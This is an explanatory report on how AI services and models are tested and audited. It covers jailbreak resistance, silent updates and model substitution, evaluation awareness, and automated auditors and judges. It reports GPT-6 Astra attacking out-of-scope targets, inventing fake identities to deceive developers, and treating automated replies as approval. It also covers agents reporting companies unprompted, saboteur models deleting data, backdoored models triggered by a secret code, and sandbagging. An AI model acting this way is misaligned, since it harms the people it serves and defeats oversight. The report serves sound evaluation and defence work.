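Attackers who adapt weaken the assumption more than repetition does. A determined attacker works out what caused each refusal and changes the next attempt, so the chance of success can rise over time. Once an attack works, the attacker can reuse it or publish it. The success rate among people who copy it could then go from almost nothing to almost 100% in a day, and testers could not have predicted that from any number of earlier failures. The people in the pilots also had little reason to persist, since GOV.UK Chat summarises public guidance and cannot pay anyone. Their failures are good evidence about curious users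 but weak evidence about a specialist willing to work on an attack for a week.

The count of 508 jailbreak attempts may also be incomplete. *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, the developers' technical documentation, describes a language model filter that labels each question as a jailbreak attempt or not. The Government Digital Service has not explained whether it used those labels to count the attempts. If it did, the 508 would exclude any attack the filter missed, and "none succeeded" would mean only that the service blocked the attacks it detected. Reviewers could look for missed attacks by reading a random sample of the conversations that the filter let through.

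Specialists have attacked the service too. A minister told Parliament in March 2026 that the Government Digital Service had worked with the AI Security Institute and with Anthropic, which supplies the model (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). According to DSIT, the institute's jailbreak assessments and a separate IT security check both found the service resilient overall, with the caveat that nobody could guarantee that every attempt would fail. This is vaguer than 508 out of 508, but it is better evidence about skilled attackers. It would be stronger still if DSIT published how long the specialists spent and what they tried.

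### What the British institute has found about safeguards

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, draws on two years of tests in which the institute's staff posed as attackers with the companies' cooperation. In every system they tested, they found a universal jailbreak, an attack that gets past the safeguards across a range of forbidden requests. The answers they extracted this way were almost as accurate as those from a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

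Some systems now take longer to break. The institute compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests for help with biological misuse. An expert broke the first in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. The second required a new attack and took more than 7 hours, roughly 40 times as long. The institute expects a novice would need far longer. It attributes the progress to extra layers of protection, such as training that makes models better at refusing, separate programs that monitor conversations, and faster repair of known jailbreaks.

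That comparison covers only two systems and one of the most heavily defended subjects, so it doesn't show that AI services in general have become 40 times harder to attack. The same report describes recent systems that fell to basic, widely available jailbreaks. Most harmful requests outside biology were much easier to get answered, and some needed no jailbreak. A model that is very well defended against questions about pathogens may therefore give a shop very little protection against a forged message from the manager.

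Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are especially hard to protect. An attacker can cheaply remove the model's trained refusals and switch off any monitoring, and the developer cannot repair copies that other people hold. If a shop builds its chatbot on such a model, the shop's filters still apply, but an attacker can practise attacks on a separate copy without appearing in the shop's logs.

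A more capable model is not necessarily more secure. The institute compared models' scores on a difficult science test with how well they withstood attacks from a public competition. Differences in capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). The institute believes resistance depends mostly on how much work the company puts into its defences.

Seven hours of expert work may already be an outdated measure of the effort a jailbreak takes. In February 2026 the institute announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Automation can replace hours of skilled work with computing time that a less skilled person could buy. A testing body that reports effort should therefore state when it ran the test and which tools it used, and repeat the measurement when better tools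 appear.

### Safeguards on and safeguards off

Testers can test the service as the public uses it, with every safeguard on, or switch off the filters to find out what the model would do if they failed. In an invented example, none of 200 forged messages gets a payment from the refund agent with its filter on, but 60 do with the filter off. The agent is secure against all 200 only while the filter stays in place.

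Britain's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, before its release, with the filters off. The institute routinely tests this way when it wants to know what a model can do, because otherwise it would partly be measuring the filter. It gave Astra security-testing work in a simulated environment and watched whether the model stayed within the permitted targets. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed a supply chain attack (tampering with software that other people will install) on targets outside its task. The figure was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and posted comments from fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews.

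Astra attacked simulated internet targets without anyone tricking it into doing so. It still did this occasionally after the institute rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed local parts of the environment were in scope. It often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it treated this reply as approval, even when it had noted in its written reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. A company that relies on an agent to ask before acting should therefore make sure that a person answers.

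The 29.2% doesn't measure how often the public version of Astra attacks software, because that version has the filters that the institute switched off, and OpenAI's system card describes additional monitoring whenever the model uses tools. Only repeating the same runs with these safeguards on could show how many of the attacks they stop. The model may also have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation, which the institute considers the main limitation of the result. Still, the institute thinks the model might attempt the same thing outside a simulation, and the test is a good reason not to rely on instructions alone to keep Astra within its authority.

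On 1 December 2026 the institute published a harder test of what models can do without their safeguards. It had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in, and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would break it. GPT-6.2 Astra broke it in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every run it completed, with a median time of 42.6 hours and a median cost of $429, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

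The network had automated protection but no security staff to notice an intruder, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than the institute had intended. The NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, warned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But the institute thinks the models' abilities probably exceed what it measured, since better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guide could improve the results. A test with the safeguards switched off therefore shows only what a model did with the tools and time available, which may be less than it can do.

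Zero Energy tested the model as an attacker, whereas a shop needs to know whether its own service can withstand an attack. The result still affects how the shop should be tested, because it changes what testers should expect a plausible attacker to be able to do. A plan that assumes only a well-paid specialist could sustain 15 hours of skilled work is no longer safe if a criminal can get an equally capable model without its filters, through a universal jailbreak or a download. According to Engadget, the NCSC has advised organisations to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as out of date.

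## Is the tested service the one the public gets?

A sound test can still measure a different service from the one customers use. Suppose testers find in March that a shop's refund agent pays the right sum in 998 of 1,000 requests, and in April the supplier rewrites the agent's instructions. The March result is then out of date. It may never have applied to customers if the testers got the model the supplier advertises and customers got a cheaper one, or if the testers' new accounts lacked the order history that shapes the agent's answers to regular customers. The agent may also have behaved better than usual because the requests looked like a test.

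### Updates without notice

Providers have ordinary reasons to change a service, such as to block a new jailbreak or cut costs. Other changes are unintended. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports three incidents in 2025 in which users of the Grok chatbot on the social network X got a version with altered system instructions. The explanations given at the time were rogue employees for two of them and a bad update for the third. A test of the model without the altered instructions would have missed all three.

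The simplest way to detect changes is to run a fixed set of questions on a schedule, mark the answers the same way each time and compare the scores. The Singapore AI Safety Institute recommends keeping a set of questions from pre-release tests for this purpose. How small a change this can detect depends on the number of questions and on how much the answers vary when the service hasn't changed. Suppose a service has a 10% chance of getting each of 1,000 questions wrong. A drop in its score must be about 2.8 × √(2 × 0.9 × 0.1/1,000), or 3.8 percentage points, for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it with a 5% risk of a false alarm. With 100 questions, the drop must be about 12 points. If the service is steadier and only 4% of results differ between runs, 1,000 questions can detect a drop of about 1.8 points.

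A tester who accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm in each weekly test will get two or three a year. Cutting the risk to 0.1% reduces that to about one every 20 years, but it raises the smallest detectable drop from 3.8 points to about 5.5.

An overall score can also hide a serious change in performance on one kind of request. Suppose one request in ten is a dispute over damaged goods, and an update cuts the agent's success on disputes from 70% to 50%. The overall score falls only from 90% to 88%, and testing with 1,000 questions has only about a one-in-three chance of detecting that drop. Scoring the 100 disputes in the set separately raises the chance of detecting the problem to more than 80%.

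The best-known study of this kind is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), in which Chen, Zaharia and Zou ran several benchmarks on different versions of ChatGPT and found substantial changes. As Chauvin and colleagues point out, the versions were openly different, so the study is good evidence that a new version can behave differently. Later writers often cite it as proof that companies change a version without telling anyone, but it is weak evidence for that. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), for example, describes changes that came without a new version name.

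Chauvin and colleagues looked for silent changes directly. Some APIs return each token (a piece of text) with the probabilities the model gave to it and to the most likely alternatives. The team sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a particular model) every hour for more than four months and asked for one token in reply. They compared each day's average probabilities with the next day's and found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or a little under one per endpoint per year. All but three of these affected open-weight models, and none affected the 19 OpenAI endpoints.

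No provider confirmed any of these changes. Two declined to give details, though one of them, Nebius AI, said it makes changes regularly. The method also can't distinguish a new model from new hardware, so nobody knows how many of the 37 changes would have mattered to users. It is best used to signal when a proper retest is needed. Hourly checks cost about $0.14 a year per endpoint, compared with $332 for a fixed set of 100 algebra questions. The method was also more sensitive when the team deleted parts of a model, detecting the loss of about a thousandth of the weights, while the algebra questions reliably detected the loss of a sixteenth.

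The team tested endpoints through OpenRouter, a large gateway to AI models, and only 23% of them returned these probabilities. A shop's chat window is unlikely to return them either. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a low-cost method that needs only the text of the replies.

### A different model from the one named

A company that sells access to a model can save money by serving a smaller one, or a quantised copy, which stores the weights less precisely and so needs less memory. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) showed how to detect this from replies alone. The tester needs a trusted source of the named model, such as a downloaded copy.

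1. Send the same 25 prompts to the trusted copy and to the suspect service, with the same settings, and collect about ten replies to each prompt from both.
2. Compare replies to the same prompt in pairs, and count the positions at which both have the same token or character.
3. Average these counts for pairs within the trusted sample, pairs within the suspect sample, and pairs with one reply from each. Suppose the averages are 12, 12 and 9. The distance between the samples is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6.
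4. Mix all the replies together, split them at random into two new groups, and calculate the distance again. Repeat this 1,000 times.
5. If only eight of the random splits give a distance of 6 or more, chance would produce such a result about 0.8% of the time, and the two sources probably differ.

In simulations, this test detected quantised models and models with a hidden watermark in a median of 77.4% of trials. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models and flagged 11. Each test cost less than $1. Some endpoints differed from Meta's version by as much as a different model would. A provider whose endpoint was flagged hasn't necessarily cheated, because a mistake in the endpoint's settings can also change the replies. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine providers tested. All of Together AI's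 endpoints passed.

Providers can evade such tests in several ways. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that when a provider substituted a quantised model for only a fifth of requests, the test did no better than chance. A provider could also recognise well-known test prompts and send those to the genuine model. Asking a chatbot which model it is doesn't help, since the provider can instruct it to give another name. Ordinary benchmarks were also too insensitive to detect the substitution. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a broad knowledge test, and its quantised copy scored 77.8%. A customer might never notice so small a difference, but would still not be getting the model they paid for.

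Other substitutions do far more harm. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined three unofficial resellers that claim to offer leading models, often to people in countries where the developer doesn't sell access. Of 24 endpoints, 11 failed a test that identifies models by their characteristic replies. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8% through Google's own API and about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues caution that replies matching another model's style support a claim of substitution but don't prove it, or show that the reseller intended to deceive. The findings don't apply to official services, and they matter to a testing body mainly because a shop, or its supplier, may have bought access from a reseller without knowing where the replies come from.

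The newest tests are much cheaper. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that asks a model to choose from a short list of numbers, letters or colours. Models differ in which options they choose most often, so 50 answers to each of five such questions are usually enough to tell one model from another. The test distinguished nearly all pairs of 16 recent models, and its 250 requests cost less than five cents for each of the four models whose costs the researchers calculated. In simulations, the researchers could also estimate what share of requests a provider had diverted, if it diverted them at random. A provider that recognises the test questions and treats them differently can still escape detection.

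The test also raises false alarms when only the settings have changed. Miao and colleagues kept the model the same but altered its instructions or other settings in up to 26 ways. With the larger alterations, the test flagged GPT-6 Sol every time. A shop's chatbot always has its own instructions, so a tester who compared it with the model without those instructions would probably flag an honest shop. These tests are more useful for checking the company that sells the shop its model, because the shop can send that company plain requests.

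### Differences between users

A service can also differ between two people using it at the same time. The developer may not offer its newest model in one person's country, or one of them may pay for a better version. The assistant may remember months of conversations with only one of them. A tester who opens a new account for every question, to keep the trials independent, tests the service as a first-time user gets it.

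A tester can measure these differences by sending identical questions at the same time from accounts that differ in only one respect, such as country, and comparing the replies with the method of Gao and colleagues. Testing the effect of memory takes more work, because the tester must first build a plausible history for each account. Statistical differences will be common and often harmless, since an assistant that knows a customer's orders should answer her differently. The tester therefore also needs to mark the replies and check whether one group of accounts gets more wrong answers.

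Companies may also try a new version on a small share of users. If 5% of accounts get the new version, a tester with ten accounts has only a 40% chance of seeing it on at least one, while a tester with 60 has a 95% chance. Much less evidence seems to have been published on differences between accounts than on updates or substitution, probably because collecting it takes so many accounts.

### When the model recognises the test

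Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. The most direct way to measure it is to ask the model. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) has 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and researchers ask a model in various ways whether each one is a test or real use. According to *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026), leading models can tell them apart much better than chance. But a model told to look for a test may find signs it would otherwise have ignored. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that asking afterwards doesn't show what the model recognised while answering.

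Researchers also search a model's written reasoning for remarks that it is probably being tested. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026), the rate of such remarks stayed below 5% in every condition for 11 of 15 models. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) also reports very few, but adds that models are probably sometimes aware of a test without writing it down. The rate therefore probably understates how often models recognize a test.

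Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can use it to train a simple classifier to separate test prompts from real ones. This worked for all six models in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026). Given one prompt of each kind, the classifier would correctly identify the test prompt more than 70% of the time. This shows that the model's internal activity differs between the two kinds of prompt, though perhaps only because their style differs. It doesn't show that the difference affects how the model responds.

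Recognising a test can change a model's behaviour, at least when researchers alter the model. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites experiments in which altering the internal activity linked to recognition changed how often models complied with harmful requests. The evidence from unaltered models is mixed. Some researchers find that models which mention a test often behave more safely, which could be because recognition makes them careful or because an obviously dangerous request prompts both the remark and the caution. Others, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), find that such remarks have little effect on behaviour. The same paper reports that one outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. Nobody has shown how far recognition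 distorts the results of an ordinary service test.

One response is to make the tests more realistic. *Petri 2.0*, released by Anthropic in January 2026, is a new version of a tool in which one AI model invents situations to test another. Its scenarios have more background detail and less obvious opportunities to misbehave. It also adds a classifier that checks each message from the auditing model and requests a new draft of any that seem implausible. Anthropic tested both changes on ten models. On Claude models, the new scenarios alone reduced stated awareness of being tested by a median of 21.7%, the classifier alone by 37.2%, and the two together by 47.3%. These are relative reductions, so with both changes, a model that had mentioned the test in 20% of transcripts would do so in about 10.5%.

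Anthropic expects unstated awareness to fall too but has no firm evidence of how much. Some clues have to stay, because testing whether an agent misuses unusual authority requires giving it that authority. For most models, rates of bad behaviour were broadly similar before and after the changes. That might mean recognising the tests had not been restraining them much, but the changes also made the tests harder to fail. Several models took less drastic action on their own initiative, probably because they missed or ignored the subtler opportunities. It is therefore unclear whether awareness had made the models look safer than they are.

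This problem is likely to be smaller for tests of reliability. A question about a late refund, copied from a real customer's message, contains little to show that it is a test. A request to help hide a fraud looks much more like a test, and so does a customer called Test User 7 whose orders all date from the same afternoon.

### Accounts, records and monitoring

The cheapest safeguard is for testers to buy ordinary accounts and not announce the test. This guards against providers giving a known tester special treatment. Zhang and colleagues likewise did not contact the resellers during their audit, in case the services changed in response. The tester should vary the time, network and payment details, since a provider could easily spot 60 accounts with the same government card. A testing body that also has an agreement with the provider can put the same questions through its official access.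 If the official results are better, that difference is itself a finding. Unannounced testing can't cover a service before its release, and it helps little if a model recognises a test from the content of the question.

If a provider gives every version of its service a name and a date, a testing body can tell which results an honest update has made out of date. The model's name is not enough, because it would have stayed the same when someone altered Grok's instructions. The service's identifier should change whenever the model, instructions, filters or tools change. The document store may change daily, so it probably needs a separate date.

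An identifier is only the provider's word, which a signed record would make harder to take back. For each reply, the provider's software would log the time and a digital fingerprint of the model and instructions (a short code that changes if they do), then add a cryptographic signature. The provider could still sign a false record, but it could not later alter the record unnoticed or easily deny having issued it, which would help a customer in a dispute over a refund.

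Secure hardware can close that gap, because the processor certifies which software and model it ran. When Cai and colleagues tried this with a small Llama model, total output fell by about 3% when the processor handled 64 requests at once and by 15% when it handled one. They consider it the strongest protection against substitution, but the provider has to adopt it, and the tester has to trust the hardware's manufacturer. *DiFR* (2025) describes a check that relies on a shared random seed, the number that determines a model's random choices. With the same seed, a trusted copy of the model should produce almost the same reply, so a substitute is much less likely to go unnoticed. For a refund agent, either method seems excessive until someone has reason to suspect the supplier, and signed records are a more proportionate requirement.

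All these methods rely on test conversations or records about the software. Only monitoring live conversations shows what happened to customers, including those with long histories and unusual accounts. It also largely avoids evaluation awareness, because the conversations are real. The Government Digital Service monitors GOV.UK Chat this way, and its staff also read logs to find out why answers fail.

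Reading real conversations intrudes on users' privacy. People tell chatbots about debts, illnesses and immigration problems, and may say less if they think an official is reading. To have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs in one in 1,000 conversations, reviewers would have to read about 3,000 chosen at random, almost all of them without faults. Software can do most of the reading, but it will miss faults that nobody designed it to find. Removing names and numbers helps, though a detailed account of someone's divorce and benefit claim may still identify them.

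A testing body should therefore not routinely collect live conversations. The provider can monitor them and hand over counts of each kind of fault, along with a small random sample of conversations with personal details removed. The testing body can check those counts by having its testers hold conversations that contain known faults and seeing whether the provider counts them. Users could also choose to send in a conversation when something goes wrong. This is much less intrusive than routine collection, but it will miss customers who believed a wrong answer and had no reason to report it.

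## Can automated systems audit other AI systems?

A testing body that sends a refund agent 1,000 requests has 1,000 conversations to mark, and a provider that monitors its live service has far more. Few organisations could pay people to read them all. Testers can give some of this work to other AI systems, which may do up to three jobs in an audit.

An AI judge grades replies by comparing them with a reference answer or a list of criteria. An automated auditor searches for faults by holding conversations with the target (the model or service under audit) and adapting to its replies. An AI reviewer reads transcripts, the full records of what an agent did, and flags runs where something went wrong. One language model can do all three jobs, but they require different abilities. For example, an auditor has to invent situations that might expose a fault, while a judge marking a sum only has to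 compare it with a known answer.

For each job, testers need to know the detection rate, which is the share of real faults that the system flags, and the false positive rate, which is the share of sound cases that it flags. Neither rate is very informative alone. For example, a system that flags everything detects every fault but also flags every sound case.

### How Petri searches for faults

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes a tool, also called Petri, in which one AI model invents situations to test another. It combines an automated auditor with a judge. For example, a tester could use Petri to check whether the model inside a hypothetical refund agent would lie about a failed payment.

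1. The tester writes a short instruction in plain English, called a seed. It tells the auditor to play a customer whose kettle arrived broken, to give the target a tool for paying refunds, and to make the payment fail.
2. The auditor, a language model with its own standing instructions, plans the conversation. It invents the shop and the customer, writes the instructions that the target will receive, and describes the payment tool to it.
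3. The auditor sends the customer's first message. When the target tries to pay the refund, the auditor writes the error message that real payment software would return.
4. If the target honestly reports the failure, the auditor can go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try again with an angrier customer.
5. A judge, also a language model, reads the transcript. It quotes the important passages, uses them to write a summary, and gives a score from 1 to 10 on each of several dozen dimensions, such as deceiving the user. Judges invented fewer details when they had to quote first.
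6. The tester sorts the transcripts by score and reads the most worrying ones.

A separate auditor works on each seed, so Petri can run many conversations at once. Anthropic once spent more than an afternoon building a test of how far models rely on their written reasoning, and later rebuilt it with Petri in about 15 minutes. This comparison slightly overstates the time Petri saved, because by then the researchers knew exactly what they wanted.

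In a run like this, the auditor makes up both the shop's instructions and its software, so it tests the model in an imaginary service. The run can show that the model will lie about a payment in those conditions, but a real shop's filter might catch the lie. To test the real service, a testing body would have to connect the auditor to the shop's chat window. The auditor could then no longer rewind the conversation or make the payment fail on demand.

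When Anthropic released Petri, it reported that the British AI Security Institute had used an early version to build evaluations for its tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The institute was therefore testing an Anthropic model with Anthropic's own tool. It could inspect and change Petri's public code, but the built-in seeds and scoring dimensions originally reflected one developer's view of what could go wrong. Petri has since become a joint project of the institute's red team and Meridian Labs, which publishes the software. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* lists more than 170 seeds and 38 dimensions, and users can write their own. Someone testing refund agents would probably need to add a dimension for whether the agent refunds the right amount.

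### The pilot on 14 models

Anthropic tried Petri on 14 leading models, using 111 seeds on subjects such as deception, flattery and help with harmful requests. Five models (two from Anthropic, two from OpenAI and one from Google) served as both auditors and judges. Each target took part in 555 conversations, one for each seed with each auditor. All five judges scored every conversation, so each target received 2,775 scores on every dimension.

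Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 had the best results on most dimensions, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and Kimi K2 had worrying scores for deceiving users. These scores are useful only for comparing models. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average deception score of about 0.07 out of 1 depends on how many of the 111 seeds tempted models to lie, so it doesn't mean that the model lies 7% of the time.

Some individual findings are more useful than the averages. In several conversations, agents with access to a company's files and email tried to report the company to outsiders for wrongdoing. The researchers changed one feature of the situation at a time and found that agents did this more often when their instructions let them act on their own and when the company's leaders were involved in the wrongdoing. Some agents even tried to report a company for putting clean water into the ocean. Any business that gives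 an agent access to its email would want to know about this behavior, even if the agent's average scores were good.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the auditors, behaved as if it were the target in about 10% of its transcripts. The auditors also used the word "curious" 233 times as often as people in a large collection of real chats, and asked nearly six times as many questions per message. These differences may help a target recognise the test. Two of the targets, reached through the gateway OpenRouter, often failed to use their tools in the right format, so a good score for either might mean only that it was unable to misbehave.

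Anthropic called the result for Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 a rough tie in its technical report, but ranked its own model, Sonnet 4.5, first by a slight margin in its announcement. The ranking may be correct, and using judges from three developers makes it more credible. But Anthropic wrote the seeds and tuned the judge's instructions to work well with one of its own models, so a testing body should not rely on such a small margin.

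### Auditors against planted faults

To measure an auditor's detection rate, researchers plant faults in a model and see whether the auditor finds them. A pilot on ordinary models cannot give this rate, because nobody knows how many faults those models have.

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes three agents that the company tested this way in 2025. One had to discover a goal that researchers had trained a model to pursue and hide. It succeeded in only 13% of attempts, partly because it tended to fix on its early ideas. When Anthropic ran many copies and combined their findings, the rate rose to 42%. Another agent wrote tests for behaviours the researchers named, and in 88% of runs its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The third searched without being told what to look for and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but it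 left people with many transcripts to read.

Anthropic acknowledges that it developed the first agent on the same puzzle it used to test it, so the 42% may be too high. A commenter on the post objected that the agents had missed two of the more dangerous behaviours: deliberately doing poor work on research tasks, and writing code that passes its tests by containing the expected answers. With only ten planted behaviours, this may be a coincidence. It could also be a real weakness, since a model that deliberately works badly looks much like one that makes honest mistakes.

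Auditors face a harder task when they don't know whether there is a fault to find. Some AI companies let customers train a model further on their own examples, and an attacker can use this to remove the model's safeguards. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) studied this kind of tampering in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*. They made eight tampered models, each with a different attack from earlier research, and five harmless models. In one attack, the model behaved normally until someone wrote to it in a secret code.

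An auditor based on Claude Sonnet 4 examined each model 20 times with each set of tools and gave it a risk score from 0 to 10. The team set the alarm threshold to give a 1% false positive rate, and the table shows the resulting detection rates.

| What the auditor could use | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| Questions to the original and altered models | 1.4% |
| A standard set of harmful requests | 19.4% |
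| The customer's training examples | 23.1% |
| Questions and training examples | 20.3% |
| Questions, training examples and harmful requests adapted to the suspected attack | 47.7% |
| All the tools, including summaries of the training examples and the ability to run code | 56.2% |

The training examples helped because they showed the auditor what to ask. In the secret code case, the auditor read three examples, worked out the code and used it to ask both models how to make a bomb. The original model gave a confused reply, while the altered one gave instructions. Without the examples, the auditor would have had to guess that a code existed and what it was. This is why Casper and colleagues argued that rigorous audits require more than querying a model from the outside.

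More tools did not always help. When Egler and colleagues set the threshold high enough to rule out any false alarm, the auditor with every tool detected only 6.2% of the tampered models, while an auditor with just the questions, training examples and adapted requests detected 45.3%. A single audit with only the questions and training examples detected 5.6% at that threshold, but the rate rose to 49.4% when another agent reviewed ten such audits and investigated further.

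A testing body that uses a shop's public chat window is closest to the auditor with the 1.4% detection rate. It can hold longer conversations than that auditor, but it has no original model for comparison. However, that rate was for attacks designed to escape detection. If a shop's chatbot misstates the refund terms, the error is visible in its replies, and an auditor who has the correct terms should find it much more easily.

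In January 2026, Anthropic researchers tested the company's own audit on five versions of a Claude model (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026, *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*). They had trained three to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, and these made little effort to hide it. The other two were harmless. Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts, and a researcher who didn't know which models were which correctly identified all five within the two hours he was given. Petri's summary reports and average scores alone exposed only one of the three saboteurs.

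The judge had almost always flagged the sabotage correctly in individual transcripts, but those transcripts barely changed the averages over thousands of conversations, in which even the harmless versions sometimes behaved erratically. The researcher found the other two saboteurs by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. Treutlein and colleagues say the averages would have been enough if the researcher had compared against the better-behaved public version of Sonnet 4.5. A testing body should therefore report the worst confirmed transcripts as well as the average, since one run in which an agent deletes a customer's records matters even if the other 999 are fine.

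### What an alarm is worth

Even with a 1% false positive rate, whether most alarms are correct also depends on how common the fault is. Suppose an AI company audits 100,000 altered models with Egler and colleagues' best single auditor.

| | 1 in 100 tampered with | 1 in 1,000 tampered with |
|---|---|---|
| Tampered models | 1,000 | 100 |
| Correct alarms (56.2%) | 562 | 56 |
| Harmless models | 99,000 | 99,900 |
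| False alarms (1%) | 990 | 999 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 36% | 5% |

In general, if p is the share of models with the fault, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, the share of alarms that are correct is pd / (pd + (1 − p)f). When faults are rare, even a small false positive rate produces more false alarms than correct ones, because there are so many more harmless models. If half the models had been tampered with, 98% of the alarms would be correct.

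The auditor that could only ask questions does far worse. If 1 in 100 models were tampered with, it would raise 14 correct alarms and 990 false ones, so a model it flagged would be only slightly more likely to have been tampered with than one picked at random. The lack of an alarm isn't very reassuring either. Even the best single auditor would miss 438 of the 1,000 tampered models. If it raised no alarm about a model, the chance of tampering would fall from 1% to about 0.4%.

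The 1% false-alarm rate is uncertain because it comes from one false alarm in 100 audits of only five harmless models, and the researchers chose the threshold using the same audits. Even if the 100 audits were independent, the true rate could plausibly be about 5%. At that rate, with the same detection rate, only about 10% of alarms would be correct if 1 model in 100 had been tampered with.

A second audit helps less if it repeats the first one's errors. If the two audits' errors were independent and 1 in 100 models had been tampered with, 97% of the models that both audits flagged would be tampered ones. But a harmless model that misleads the auditor once is likely to do so again. For instance, the model that Egler and colleagues trained on Kashmiri text sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, although its answers were not very useful. A second check will therefore reveal more if it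 uses different evidence, such as a person's reading of the training examples.

Because of these numbers, a testing body should not publicly name a company based on an automated alarm alone. It can still use alarms to decide what to examine first. In the 1 in 100 example, investigators who followed up every alarm would examine 1,552 models instead of 100,000 and find more than half of the tampered ones.

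### Grading answers

An AI judge can also make a very reliable service look less reliable than it is, because the judge's mistakes can outnumber the service's. Suppose a refund agent handles 998 of 1,000 requests correctly, and a judge spots both errors but wrongly fails 1% of the correct replies. The judge will report about 12 errors, six times the real number, and the agent will appear to miss a 99.5% accuracy criterion that it actually met.

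A tester who knows the judge's detection rate d and false positive rate f can correct for this. If the judge flags a share q of the replies, the estimated true error rate is (q − f) / (d − f). Here that is (0.012 − 0.01) / (1 − 0.01), or about 0.2%, which matches the true rate. But the estimate is very sensitive to f. If f could be anywhere from 0.8% to 1.2%, the estimated error rate could be anywhere from 0.4% to zero. For a service with so few errors, it is better to use the judge only to flag possible errors, then confirm each one.

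Automated judges seem to work best with narrow questions. In the institutes' joint tests of agents, the judges' ratings matched people's more often on specific yes-or-no criteria than on whether an agent had behaved safely. Replacing "was the reply good?" with ten specific questions may therefore help more than switching to a more capable judge.

A judge with a faulty answer key will also mark correct replies as wrong. AI can help by checking the test before anyone uses it. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave language models each task's instructions, reference solution, marking software and technical settings, and asked them to look for contradictions. In a benchmark of 102 scientific tasks that experts had already reviewed several times, the models found 12 faults that the benchmark's creators later confirmed. One task's instructions called for drugs to be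 listed as chemical formulas, but the marking software checked for their names.

The team also had five models check 50 biology tasks in which experts had independently corrected 24 faults. The best model found 13 of the faults, and the five together found 20, for less than $15. All five also noticed that one reference solution silently left out two samples, an omission the experts had not corrected.

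The models produced 383 findings, many of them duplicates. Tu and colleagues took less than an hour to sort through the 272 that matched none of the experts' corrections, and found five likely faults. Their study doesn't give a false positive rate, because nobody knows every fault in the 50 tasks. But a testing body that writes its own questions could spend $15 and an hour on this kind of check before sending them to a service.

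### Reviewing transcripts

An AI reviewer can read an agent's transcript after a run or check each action just before the agent takes it. In October 2026, Zhang, Yang and Xu tested the second approach in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the reviewer. They replayed 149 saved runs of agents doing simulated office work, 81 of which had ended in harm. When the reviewer checked every action, it flagged 81.5% of the harmful runs and 11.8% of the safe ones.

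To reduce the number of checks, the team also tried fixed rules that chose which actions the reviewer saw. A rule might select a message to an outsider if the agent had just opened a confidential file. Sonnet 5.5, the reviewer, refined both the rules and its own instructions using separate runs. The average number of checks per run then fell from about eight to just over two. The detection rate fell to 72.8%, and the false positive rate fell to 5.9% (four of 68 safe runs, down from eight). The rules missed some harmful browser clicks because the records identified buttons by number, not name.

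Some of these detections were accidental. Anthropic's safety filter sometimes blocked requests to review transcripts because the transcripts contained harmful content, and the researchers counted each blocked request as an alarm. Of the 59 harmful runs that the cheaper method flagged, 14 were flagged only because the request was blocked. Without them, the detection rate might be as low as 55.6%. In one case, the filter blocked a request because the agent's task included taking screenshots "silently", and it allowed the same request when that word was removed.

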